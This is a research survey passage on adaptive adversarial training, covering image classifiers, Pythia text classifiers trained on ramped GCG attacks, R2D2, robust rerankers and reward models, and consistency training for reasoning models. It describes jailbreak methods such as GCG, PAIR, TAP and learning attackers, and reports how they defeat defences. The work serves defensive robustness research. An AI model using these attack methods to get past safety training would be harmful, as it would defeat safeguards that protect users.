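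That small lead disappeared under stronger attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on about 50 published models. MMA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%, while that of Mądry and colleagues' model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Most of the difference came from the choice of loss. MMA kept 50.12% accuracy against an improved PGD attack on the usual loss, but 41.74% against the same kind of search with another loss, aimed at specific wrong classes. Mądry and colleagues' model scored within half a point of 44.5% on both.

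The criticism doesn't apply to every MMA model. On handwritten digits, MMA still beat Mądry and colleagues' model under AutoAttack, by 91.40% to 88.50%. Its CIFAR-10 result for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance also barely changed.

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) compares MMA with standard adversarial training more closely, using the same network, learning rate and batch size for both, though the paper proposes a rival method. Clean accuracy was almost identical. MMA was a percentage point more accurate under 20-step PGD, but under AutoAttack its accuracy was 44.52%, compared with 51.92% for standard training.

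Ding and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The closest work to one is DyART, a later margin method that Xu and colleagues presented in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They found that moving the boundary away from some images often moves it closer to others that were already vulnerable, so DyART prioritises the smallest margins. As *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) explains, DyART also measures distance to an approximate "soft" boundary, because finding the nearest point on the true one takes too much computation. Xu and colleagues report improved robustness, which supports pursuing larger margins but not MMA's own results.

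### Customized adversarial training

Cheng and colleagues' rule is simpler and adds almost no computation. (It is unrelated to continuous adversarial training, which has the same initials.) Each image starts with a radius of zero. In every epoch, the trainer attacks the image with a radius about 1.3 larger than the stored one and keeps the increase only if the attack fails. The model then trains on the result of that same attack. An image's radius never decreases and cannot exceed 8.

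The method also softens the label as the radius grows:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here u is a random mixture of all the classes, and c is 10 when ε is measured on a 0–1 pixel scale. At the maximum radius, about 31% of the label's weight moves from the correct class to the mixture. The reasoning is that a model should be less certain about an image that an attack has pushed towards the boundary.

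The reported results were far better than those of any other method in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.48% and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 73.38%, compared with 87.30% and 52.68% for standard adversarial training. The adaptive radius alone doesn't explain these results, because neither it nor the softened labels improved robustness much when Cheng and colleagues tested them separately on a smaller network.

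The 73% may also overstate the model's robustness. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that softened labels interfere with most gradient-based attacks without making a model truly robust, and that changing the step size or restarting the attack exposes the weakness. The model that scored 73% scored only 61.88% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. Adding that loss to training raised the score to 71.67% but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Cheng and colleagues also tried attacks of up to 500 steps, which lowered accuracy by only about two points, and attacks transferred from other models. They did not test AutoAttack, which came out a month later.

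### Larger radii for images that are hard to fool

Fakorede and colleagues use vulnerability-aware budgets, which set the radius directly from the model's prediction on the unaltered image:

$$\varepsilon_i = 8\,\exp(\alpha\, m_i)$$

The quantity m is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. With α at 0.58, an image with m = 0.9 gets a radius of 13.5, one on the decision boundary (m = 0) gets 8, and a misclassified image with m = −0.5 gets 6. Computing the radius requires no extra attack.

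An attack raises the loss by roughly the radius times the size of the gradient. High-loss images tend to have larger gradients, so the same radius raises their loss more, and robust images need a larger radius for the attack to be useful. This estimate assumes that the loss is linear within the radius, which is only approximately true.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.92% to 54.16%, and clean accuracy rose from 86.21% to 86.82%. Accuracy also rose by two points under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. However, the method used a radius of only 4 for the first 80 of its 110 training epochs, and the baseline had no such warm-up.

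Testing different α values helps separate the effect of the warm-up from the effect of varying the radius. At α = 0.1 the radii stay between about 7.2 and 8.8, so the method is close to a fixed radius of 8 after a warm-up. That model reached 88.93% accuracy on clean images and 51.67% under AutoAttack. The warm-up therefore explains the gain in clean accuracy, and the wider spread of radii at a higher α added about 2.5 points of robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. However, a higher α also raises the radius for every correctly classified image, and Fakorede and colleagues did not compare the rule with a fixed radius of the same average size.

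Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, used one-step attacks and changed the radius for one group of images at a time. They divided each batch into four groups by the model's confidence in the correct class. Raising the radius from 8 to 16 caused catastrophic overfitting when applied to the lowest-confidence group, but not when applied to the highest-confidence group. With 32 groups, lowering the radius to 4 for the lowest-confidence images raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and PGD accuracy by 0.47 points.

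In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (SAAT), Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) fix a target loss ρ instead of a radius. They increase each image's radius from zero, two units at a time, until the attack reaches the target or the radius reaches a maximum. With the standard cross-entropy loss, a target of 1.5 means the attack stops when the probability of the correct class falls to 22%. As the model improves, reaching the same target requires a larger radius. The search makes training slower, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so the adaptive arm also received more computation in this comparison.

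Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the two halves of the rule separately. One version kept the maximum radius at 8 and only weakened attacks on images where the model was easily fooled. The other raised the maximum so that attacks were stronger on images where the model was hard to fool. The table gives accuracy at each run's most robust checkpoint and, in the last column, at the end of training.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, final model |
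|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 8 | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% | 42.88% |
| Weaker on easy images (maximum 8, target 1.5) | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% | 42.77% |
| Stronger on hard images (maximum 14, target 1.7) | 76.37% | 56.31% | 48.86% | 47.17% |

Weakening attacks on easily fooled images left PGD accuracy unchanged but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by almost three points. MMA shows the same pattern, and both methods train on attacks that stop as soon as they succeed. Vulnerability-aware budgets also shrink the radius for misclassified images, but the attack still searches for the worst case within it, which may be why AutoAttack accuracy did not fall in the same way.

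Strengthening attacks on the other images helped mostly by reducing robust overfitting. The final model's accuracy under AutoAttack rose by more than four points, but the best checkpoint gained only 0.63 points and lost 5.65 points of clean accuracy. When Yu and colleagues added the rule to a method that already limits robust overfitting, the final model's gain disappeared. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026), the journal version, keeps the loss target and reports substantial gains over standard training.

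### Where the rules disagree

All five methods give small radii to images that are easy to fool, but they differ on how strongly to attack the others. The robustness figures below come from different tests, so they show how each method changes from its own baseline but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Images attacked hardest | Clean, fixed to adaptive | Robust, fixed to adaptive | Test |
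|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAAT | Those that keep resisting, often well beyond 8 | 86.85% to 91.34% | 44.84% to 46.54% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| MMA | Those with margins just under d_max | 86.21% to 86.29% | 51.92% to 44.52% | AutoAttack |
| Customized adversarial training | Those that keep resisting, up to 8 | 87.30% to 93.48% | 52.68% to 73.38% | PGD |
| Vulnerability-aware budgets | Those classified most confidently, up to about 14 | 86.21% to 86.82% | 51.92% to 54.16% | AutoAttack |
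| SAAT | Those whose loss rises slowest, up to 14 | 82.02% to 76.37% | 48.23% to 48.86% | AutoAttack |

MMA stops attacking an image once its margin is large enough, whereas vulnerability-aware budgets give such images the strongest attacks. IAAT and MMA train on misclassified images without altering them, while vulnerability-aware budgets still give them an attack radius of at least 4.5.

A related group of methods keeps the radius fixed and gives easily fooled images more weight in the loss, which is nearly the opposite policy. Fakorede and colleagues tested two of these, GAIRAT and MAIL, which beat standard training under PGD but scored only 42.29% and 47.11% under AutoAttack. Only vulnerability-aware budgets and SAAT improved on a fixed radius under AutoAttack, and both used radii larger than 8 for robust images.

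### What changes in language

The argument from distance assumes that a large enough change to an image changes its correct label. A harmful request has no comparable limit. Adding 20 or 200 tokens of gibberish to a request for bomb-making instructions does not make it harmless, so the model should still give a safe answer. Hu and colleagues could therefore leave the embedding radius unlimited, whereas an unlimited attack on an image could replace the bird with a deer.

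An attacker that rewords prompts, such as PAIR, can turn a harmful request into an innocent one. This can happen on the first rewrite or never, so limiting the number of queries would not prevent it. The trainer would need to check that each rewritten prompt is still a request for the same harmful thing.

Testing whether an attack succeeded is also harder than with an image classifier, which gives one label, because a chat model can answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, a check based on one sampled answer would find no failure nine times out of ten, and a rule like IAAT's would usually raise the attack strength. A version for language models would need several samples per prompt and a reliable judge.

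An attack that is too strong can still cause overrefusal, but on prompts other than the one attacked. None of the image rules would detect this, because each sets the radius using only the model's behaviour on the attacked image. To prevent overrefusal, a method for setting per-prompt limits would also have to test the model on similar harmless requests.

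## Text classifiers facing longer attacks each round

Text classifiers avoid some of these difficulties because they give a single label, and a spam email is still spam after an attacker adds ten tokens of gibberish. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers to study how robustness changes with model size and computation. They used a ramped schedule, running the training attack for more steps each round.

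### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of ten language models pretrained on the same data. The models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters when a classification layer replaces the usual output layer. Howe and colleagues also adversarially trained versions of Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Each of the six classification tasks has two possible labels. In Spam, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless, it picks which of two conversations shows an AI assistant being more helpful or more harmless, respectively. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether two strings are the same, and in WordLength, which of two words is longer. These models don't write answers, so the training results include no measure of overrefusal, but accuracy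 on unattacked text usually held steady or improved during training.

The main training attack, GCG, uses a ten-token suffix throughout, although suffix length is another way to set strength. Howe and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each text, testing 128 candidate replacements at every step. They also used RandomToken, which tries one set of ten random tokens after another until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out, and BEAST, which builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

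### The ramp

Training takes place in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current model as the target.
2. Add the attacked texts to a pool, which therefore holds 200r texts in round r.
3. Draw 1,000 training examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from 20,000 clean texts.
4. Train the model on those examples and save a checkpoint.

The number of GCG steps in round r of R is

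$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \frac{r}{R}\,(k_{\text{end}} - k_{\text{start}})$$

with k_start = 8 and k_end = 64. Howe and colleagues set R to 8 for the 1-billion-parameter model, so each round adds seven steps. Smaller models get more rounds and larger ones fewer, within limits of 5 and 60. The table applies the formula to three Pythia models, counting rounds from 1 and leaving the results unrounded.

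| Model | Rounds | Steps in round 1 | Steps in round 3 | Steps in round 5 | Steps in final round | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 5 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 64 | 64 | 41.6 |
| 1B | 8 | 15 | 29 | 43 | 64 | 39.5 |
| 14M | 60 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 64 | 36.5 |

Howe and colleagues introduced the ramp because an attack of fixed strength rarely succeeds in later rounds, once the model is robust to it. The ramp reduces this problem but does not remove it. The attack success rate eventually fell below 5% for models of every size, so probably fewer than ten of the 200 attacks added in a late round would succeed.

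The formula contains only the round number and the total number of rounds, so all 200 texts in a round get the same number of steps, including those that fool the model on the second step and those that never do. Optimising each suffix separately tailors its tokens to the text but does not adjust the attack's strength for that text. Unlike the schedule in curriculum adversarial training, the ramp also does not depend on the model's overall accuracy.

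Sampling from the pool, however, does depend on individual examples. Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, Howe and colleagues rank them by loss and by how recently they were added, average the two ranks, and favour texts with high averages. A text ranked about 140 places above another is twice as likely to be drawn. The recipe combines an attack that gets longer each round with a per-example rule for choosing what to train on, and no experiment separates their effects.

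### The missing comparison with a fixed schedule

Howe and colleagues do not compare the ramp with a fixed schedule. On several tasks, ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, which shows that the recipe as a whole works but not that the ramp helped. A fair control for the 1B model would use about 40 steps in each of the eight rounds, which takes almost the same amount of search as the ramp. A second control could use 64 steps throughout, which would need 62% more search steps than the ramp but would show whether the weaker early attacks improve training or only save compute.

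An earlier stage of the same project used a fixed schedule. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of up to 909 million parameters on ten-step GCG attacks for up to 30 rounds. They then tested the models on 30-step attacks, which fool undefended models almost every time. Their blog post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), reports that after ten rounds the attack success rate on Spam was below 30% even for the smaller models. On another task, the rate levelled off at around 50% for the smaller models but fell below 20% for the larger ones.

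Training on a fixed, fairly weak attack can therefore protect a classifier against an attack three times as long. But the two stages of the project also differed in the amount of clean data, the sampling from the pool and the strength of the test attack, so comparing their scores would not show the effect of lengthening the attack each round.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) offers some evidence on the effect of attack strength alone, from a classifier that detects machine-written text. Raising the maximum number of queries the attacker could make during training lowered the attack success rate for all seven test attacks. For a paraphrasing attack, the rate fell from 10.80% at the lowest query limit to 3.45% at the highest. If the same holds for GCG, the ramp could help simply because it ends with strong attacks, which a fixed schedule could use from the start.

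### Stopping each attack at its first success

The ramp would become a per-example rule if GCG stopped as soon as the model chose the wrong label. Each text would then get only as many steps as it needed, up to the round's value of k. With a classifier, this check would add very little computation, because GCG already runs the model on every candidate suffix.

Stopping each search once its attack succeeds would save the most steps early in training. Suppose 90% of attacks in the 1B model's first round succeed, after an average of five steps. The average search would then take 6 steps instead of 15. In a final round with an attack success rate of 5%, at least 95% of searches would still run for all 64 steps, so stopping early could save at most 5%. The first four rounds account for only about a third of the model's total search steps, which limits the overall saving.

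The training examples would also be milder, because each search would end with the first suffix that works. With two labels, that suffix pushes the probability of the correct label just below 50%, which gives a loss of about 0.69. Many successful attacks would have similar losses, so ranking the pool by loss would be less useful for finding the worst failures. Milder examples may also teach the model less, as Yu and colleagues' image experiments suggest.

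RandomToken already stops at its first success, with a limit that rises from 1,024 to 2,048 tries over training. Each try starts again with new random tokens, so stopping early saves computation but does not make the suffix milder. RandomToken therefore does not test the effect of stopping at the first success for GCG.

### Larger and smaller models

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. Before adversarial training, the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model was easier to fool on Spam than the 124-million-parameter one. With adversarial training, larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation in total, because each round required more.

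By round 5 of the ramp, the 12B model trains on 64-step attacks, while the 14M model trains on attacks of about 13 steps. Larger models could therefore improve faster per round partly because they face stronger attacks. Stronger attacks can't be the whole explanation, since Howe and colleagues found the same advantage in their earlier experiments, where every model faced ten-step attacks in every round.

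Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published data under a plan registered in advance. The main analysis measured how much training eight Pythia models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, needed before a 128-step GCG attack succeeded on no more than 10% of Spam emails. For a model with N parameters,

$$\text{training compute} \propto N^{0.60}, \qquad \text{training examples} \propto N^{-0.42}$$

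A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the compute but roughly 60% fewer examples. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, so the defence's share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The 95% interval for the compute exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, and the estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

Canale warns that the ramp may bias this result. Smaller models train for many rounds against weak attacks, which probably inflates their compute and makes compute appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the exponent for them alone was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the ramp biased the result.

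Howe and colleagues varied the number of rounds so that models of every size would use a similar amount of computation, but the limits of 5 and 60 rounds prevent this for the largest and smallest models. If total training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by rounds, the 12B model uses about eight times as much as the 1B model, and the 14M model uses about one sixteenth as much as the 1B model.

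### Attacks not used in training

Models of every size trained on GCG also resisted BEAST. They also withstood 128-step GCG, which is twice as long as the longest attack in training, though this tests a stronger version of the attack used in training rather than a new one.

The models were less robust when the attacker moved the adversarial tokens. When the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the text, larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, although Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed. They had suggested in an earlier blog post that larger models might learn to ignore the last ten tokens if those tokens look suspicious, which would explain why robustness to suffixes did not carry over to prefixes.

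Training on RandomToken gave much weaker protection against GCG. Howe and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR of small models from above 95% to below 75%, and that large models benefited less. In the earlier experiments, large models had benefited more. On Spam, ASR fell below 25% within four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% or higher after ten rounds for smaller ones. Those experiments tested with ten-step GCG and the later ones with up to 128 steps, which may explain some of the difference. In Canale's reanalysis of the later data, the ASR of 128-step GCG stayed above 10% for every model trained on RandomToken on each of four tasks.

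### The compute balance between attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 2% after different amounts of adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, and s is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope was below 1 at every size they studied. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the training would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their computation would have more than enough to keep up, so at these sizes attackers gain when both sides double their spending. The slope was worse still for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

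Larger models had higher curves, meaning that defence using the same share of pretraining compute gave them more protection. Howe and colleagues infer that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. But their slopes compare how fast attack and defence compute grow, not the amounts used. A is the compute used to attack a single text, while D covers all of adversarial training.

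The balance also depends on how efficiently the defender finds attacks. Howe and colleagues suggest that replacing GCG with attacks on a model's internal vectors could improve the slope for defenders. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* takes that approach with similar classifiers and reduces the computation per training step by a further 29.6% compared with standard training on internal attacks, with a moderate loss of robustness. A constant saving of this kind reduces the defender's total computation but doesn't change the slope. The slope would improve only if the savings grew as training continued. Stopping GCG at its first success saves less as training continues.

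Attackers can also save computation by choosing a different attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chat models on half of a set of harmful requests, counting each attack only up to its first success. From the 0.5B to the 7B model, the computation rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that puts requests into ready-made jailbreak templates. Much of the increase for GCG comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters. The template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the 7B model, with about a seventeenth of GCG's computation. A defender who tests only with GCG could therefore greatly overestimate the computation needed to jailbreak a large chat model.

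## Language models trained on one attack and tested on others

Howe and colleagues' text classifiers learned to resist adversarial suffixes but not adversarial tokens at the start of the text. Longer attacks during training might not have helped, because they would still have produced only suffixes.

A training attack can be too weak or too narrow. A weak attack searches the right kind of input but misses the worst cases, so the trained model fails when someone runs the same attack for longer. Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme example of this. A narrow attack leaves out whole kinds of input, so a model that resists even a very thorough version of it may still fail against other kinds of attack. Setting the strength for each example can correct weakness but not narrowness, because a suffix attack doesn't reword the request at any strength.

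Running the training attack for longer against the trained model directly tests whether the attack was too weak during training. If the model fails against a different kind of attack, the result is harder to interpret, because training with a stronger attack might have prevented that failure too. The best evidence comes from training at several attack strengths and checking whether the different kind of attack succeeds less often as strength increases.

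### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) is the method that Mazeika and colleagues used in 2024 to train a chat model against GCG. Because GCG is so slow, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them gradually. Each prompt comes with a target, the harmful text that GCG tries to make the model produce. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
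2. Run five more GCG steps on each one against the current model, continuing from where the last search stopped.
3. Update the model on the eight results and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

For a prompt x with target t and a standard refusal r, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log f_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{chat}}$$

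where f is the probability that the model gives to a text and L_chat is the loss on ordinary conversations. The first term makes the harmful text less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely.

R2D2 uses a fixed schedule of five search steps each time a prompt is drawn, but the total number of steps per prompt varies. At the end of training, after 500 updates, the average prompt has had about 50 steps since its last reset, some have had many more, and a few have had none. These differences come from the random draws and resets, not from how well the model resists each prompt.

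Mazeika and colleagues started from the base model Mistral 7B and compared their trained model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 400 harmful requests.

| Test attack | What it does to the request | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it unchanged | about 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG | Adds an optimised suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
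| Human jailbreaks | Puts it into templates that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a jailbreak template around it | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Has a language model write new prompts from earlier ones | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite it repeatedly | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Works like PAIR, but explores several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

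R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate to nearly zero but lowered TAP's by less than six percentage points. On the 200 requests that needed no supporting context, GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues plotted the progress of GCG, the attack used to train R2D2, against the number of search steps and found that it could not reach a low loss on the model. R2D2 resisted a thorough version of its training attack but failed against another kind of prompt, which suggests that the gap comes from training on too narrow a range of attacks rather than on too weak an attack. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several diverse attacks at once.

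Results on requests with a supporting passage of context also fit this explanation. R2D2 answered 48% of these requests harmfully when there was no attack, but only 21% when GCG added a suffix. This suggests that the model had partly learned to treat the suffix itself as a reason to refuse.

Some attacks that differ from GCG, including human jailbreaks and AutoDAN, did become much less successful. Both usually keep the original request inside a longer template, whereas PAIR and TAP reword it, so the model may have learned to recognise the wording of harmful requests. Comparing R2D2 with Zephyr 7B also exaggerates what the suffixes contributed, because Zephyr answered about two thirds of harmful requests with no attack. Much of R2D2's gain could therefore come from learning to refuse plain harmful requests. A fairer control would train on the same requests and refusals without suffixes.

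R2D2's refusals of harmless requests such as "Tell me a story" may have a similar cause. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote these requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful requests, and concluded that the model had overfitted to that style. The loss may also have contributed, because they could not find a model that was both robust and useful when they used its first term in their own embedding-based training. Mazeika and colleagues had found R2D2 only modestly worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, where it scored 6.0 and Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5.

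### Text scoring models at three training strengths

R2D2 used only one training strength, so we can't tell from it whether stronger training would have protected against rewording. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) varied the strength. It studied models that score text, including rerankers, which order search results by relevance, and reward models, which rate a chat model's answers. Failure is easy to define for these models because they should never score an irrelevant passage above a relevant one or a bad answer above a good one.

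Tamber and colleagues trained separate models on several kinds of attack:

- Simple edits misspell, repeat, delete or reorder words.
- HotFlip swaps tokens using gradients, much as GCG does.
- PGD perturbs the embeddings.
- Injection training inserts unrelated sentences and, for rerankers, the search query itself.

Every training attack took a single step. For most methods, the three settings changed only the weight of a penalty on texts whose scores rose under attack. For PGD, they changed the perturbation radius, so only the PGD settings varied attack strength in the strict sense. The medium setting had the lowest loss on unattacked validation data. Each model trained on a fixed schedule, and changing a weight or radius adds no computation, so the three settings used essentially the same amount of computation.

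The tests were much more demanding than the training. For simple edits and HotFlip, a search tried 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps. An inserted sentence counted as a success if it raised the score of a relevant passage or good answer. An inserted query counted as a success if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion.

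| Model and training attack | Test attack | No adversarial training | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, simple edits | Simple edits | 94.2% | 91.1% | 75.6% | 30.2% |
| Reranker, simple edits | Inserted sentence | 21.1% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 23.4% |
| Reranker, HotFlip | HotFlip | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Reranker, HotFlip | Inserted sentence | 21.1% | 22.4% | 21.8% | 18.6% |
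| Reranker, PGD | Inserted query | 3.08% | 2.98% | 3.29% | 4.86% |
| Reward model, HotFlip | HotFlip | 95.3% | 93.7% | 68.3% | 42.0% |
| Reward model, HotFlip | Simple edits | 93.3% | 87.7% | 73.7% | 30.3% |
| Reward model, PGD | Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 3.97% | 1.99% | 4.01% |

Higher strength settings clearly helped against the training attack and sometimes against related ones. The reward model trained on HotFlip became much harder to fool with simple edits, even though it had not trained on them. The lower settings were too weak for these attacks. The reranker trained on HotFlip improved little after the medium setting, but its penalty weight rose only fourfold from weak to strong, while the reward model's rose about a thousandfold.

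Training on stronger attacks did not reliably help against inserted content. A reranker trained on simple edits was slightly worse than an untrained one at every setting, and strong PGD training raised the success of inserted queries by more than half. Training on insertions worked far better, cutting the success of inserted sentences to 0.20% for the medium-strength reranker and 0.03% for the reward model. But its protection was also narrow, since HotFlip fooled the reranker trained on insertions in an average of 52 steps, compared with 62 for the untrained one.

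This is stronger evidence than R2D2 provides that the robustness is narrow, because Tamber and colleagues increased the strength and attacks unlike the one used in training still worked. But it applies most directly to penalty weights. They did not test whether longer searches during training would have improved robustness to insertions. They also did not attack the PGD-trained models with many-step PGD, which would have revealed any catastrophic overfitting.

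Training on simple edits, HotFlip, PGD and insertions together gave broader protection than training on a single attack. At medium settings, attack success rates against the combined reward model were 62.7% for simple edits, 64.7% for HotFlip and 0.03% for inserted sentences. It did slightly better on simple edits and HotFlip than the models trained on those attacks alone. The combined training also used more computation, so the variety of attacks may not account for all of the improvement. Accuracy on normal tasks, a rough counterpart to overrefusal here, hardly changed. The combined reranker's score rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward model's fell from 63.3 to 62.9.

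Reward models can also be exploited in ordinary use, because a chat model trained to raise its reward may find answers that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter chat models using ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. With the stricter of two limits on how far the chat model could drift, a language-model judge preferred the answers from the strong combined defence 45.8% of the time and those from the ordinary reward model 38.9% of the time. The medium and strong defences did not differ significantly.

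The size of the test attack greatly affects how good a defence looks. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model that had trained on simple edits at the strong setting. An attack that could try about 8,000 candidate texts succeeded 9.3% of the time, while one that could try 16 times as many succeeded 78.0%.

### Consistency training against an attacker that learns

Even a large fixed search does not adapt to a particular model's weaknesses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) found that 12 published defences, most with a reported ASR near zero, failed against attackers who adapted to them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, 2026) therefore trained a new attacker against each defended model. They compared two defences that use the same attack prompts for training in different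 ways.

Both defences use pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of the same request. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the original model's answer to the plain request, normally a refusal, and trains the model to give that answer to the jailbreak. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the vectors it computes internally while reading a prompt. It minimises

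$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{jailbreak}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

where h is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, θ is the model in training and θ₀ is the original model. The sum covers only the tokens that end both prompts, usually about six formatting tokens just before the answer begins. ACT therefore never trains on an answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* and found that BCT protected better than ACT against jailbreaks. They tested models without extended reasoning, but Shah and colleagues used five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. On these models, BCT has to train on the whole chain of thought, while ACT still trains on the same few tokens.

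For each model, Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs, with jailbreaks produced by PAIR, and 100 harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour. They selected the data example by example, keeping jailbreaks that had worked on the undefended model, but neither defence changed the attacks during training or set a strength for each one. Both defences used the same data, but BCT took more computation because it processes far more text per example.

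The learning attacker was a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote jailbreaks and received a reward when they worked. It started from PAIR-style examples and made about 1,800 attempts against each target during training. In the test, it got 40 attempts per request, split into eight sessions of five rounds. One harmful answer counted as success. The table compares it with fixed jailbreak templates on requests that the defended models had not trained on.

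| Model | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, ACT | Fixed, BCT | Learning, no defence | Learning, ACT | Learning, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15.3% |

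Testing only with fixed templates would have been misleading for some models. On Gemma, the defences were only three points apart under fixed templates but 24 apart under the learning attacker. On Phi-4, BCT looked marginally better under fixed templates, but not under the learning attacker.

The learning attacker was sometimes weaker than fixed templates, though. It broke the BCT version of Qwen3-1.7B on 36% of requests, while the templates succeeded on 51%. A low success rate for a learning attacker may therefore mean only that the attacker learned badly.

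Shah and colleagues also separated the 15 requests the attacker had trained on from 85 that were new to it. The defended models had not trained on either group.

| Model | ACT, 15 seen by attacker | ACT, 85 unseen | BCT, 15 seen by attacker | BCT, 85 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 14% | 60% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
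| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 0% | 67% | 6% |

The BCT version of Phi-4 looks safe on unseen requests, but the attacker succeeded on two thirds of the requests it had practised on. Someone who wants the answer to a particular request can practise on it, so the result on unseen requests understates the risk. Most of the other differences are too uncertain to interpret because there were only 15 seen requests, and with so few, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

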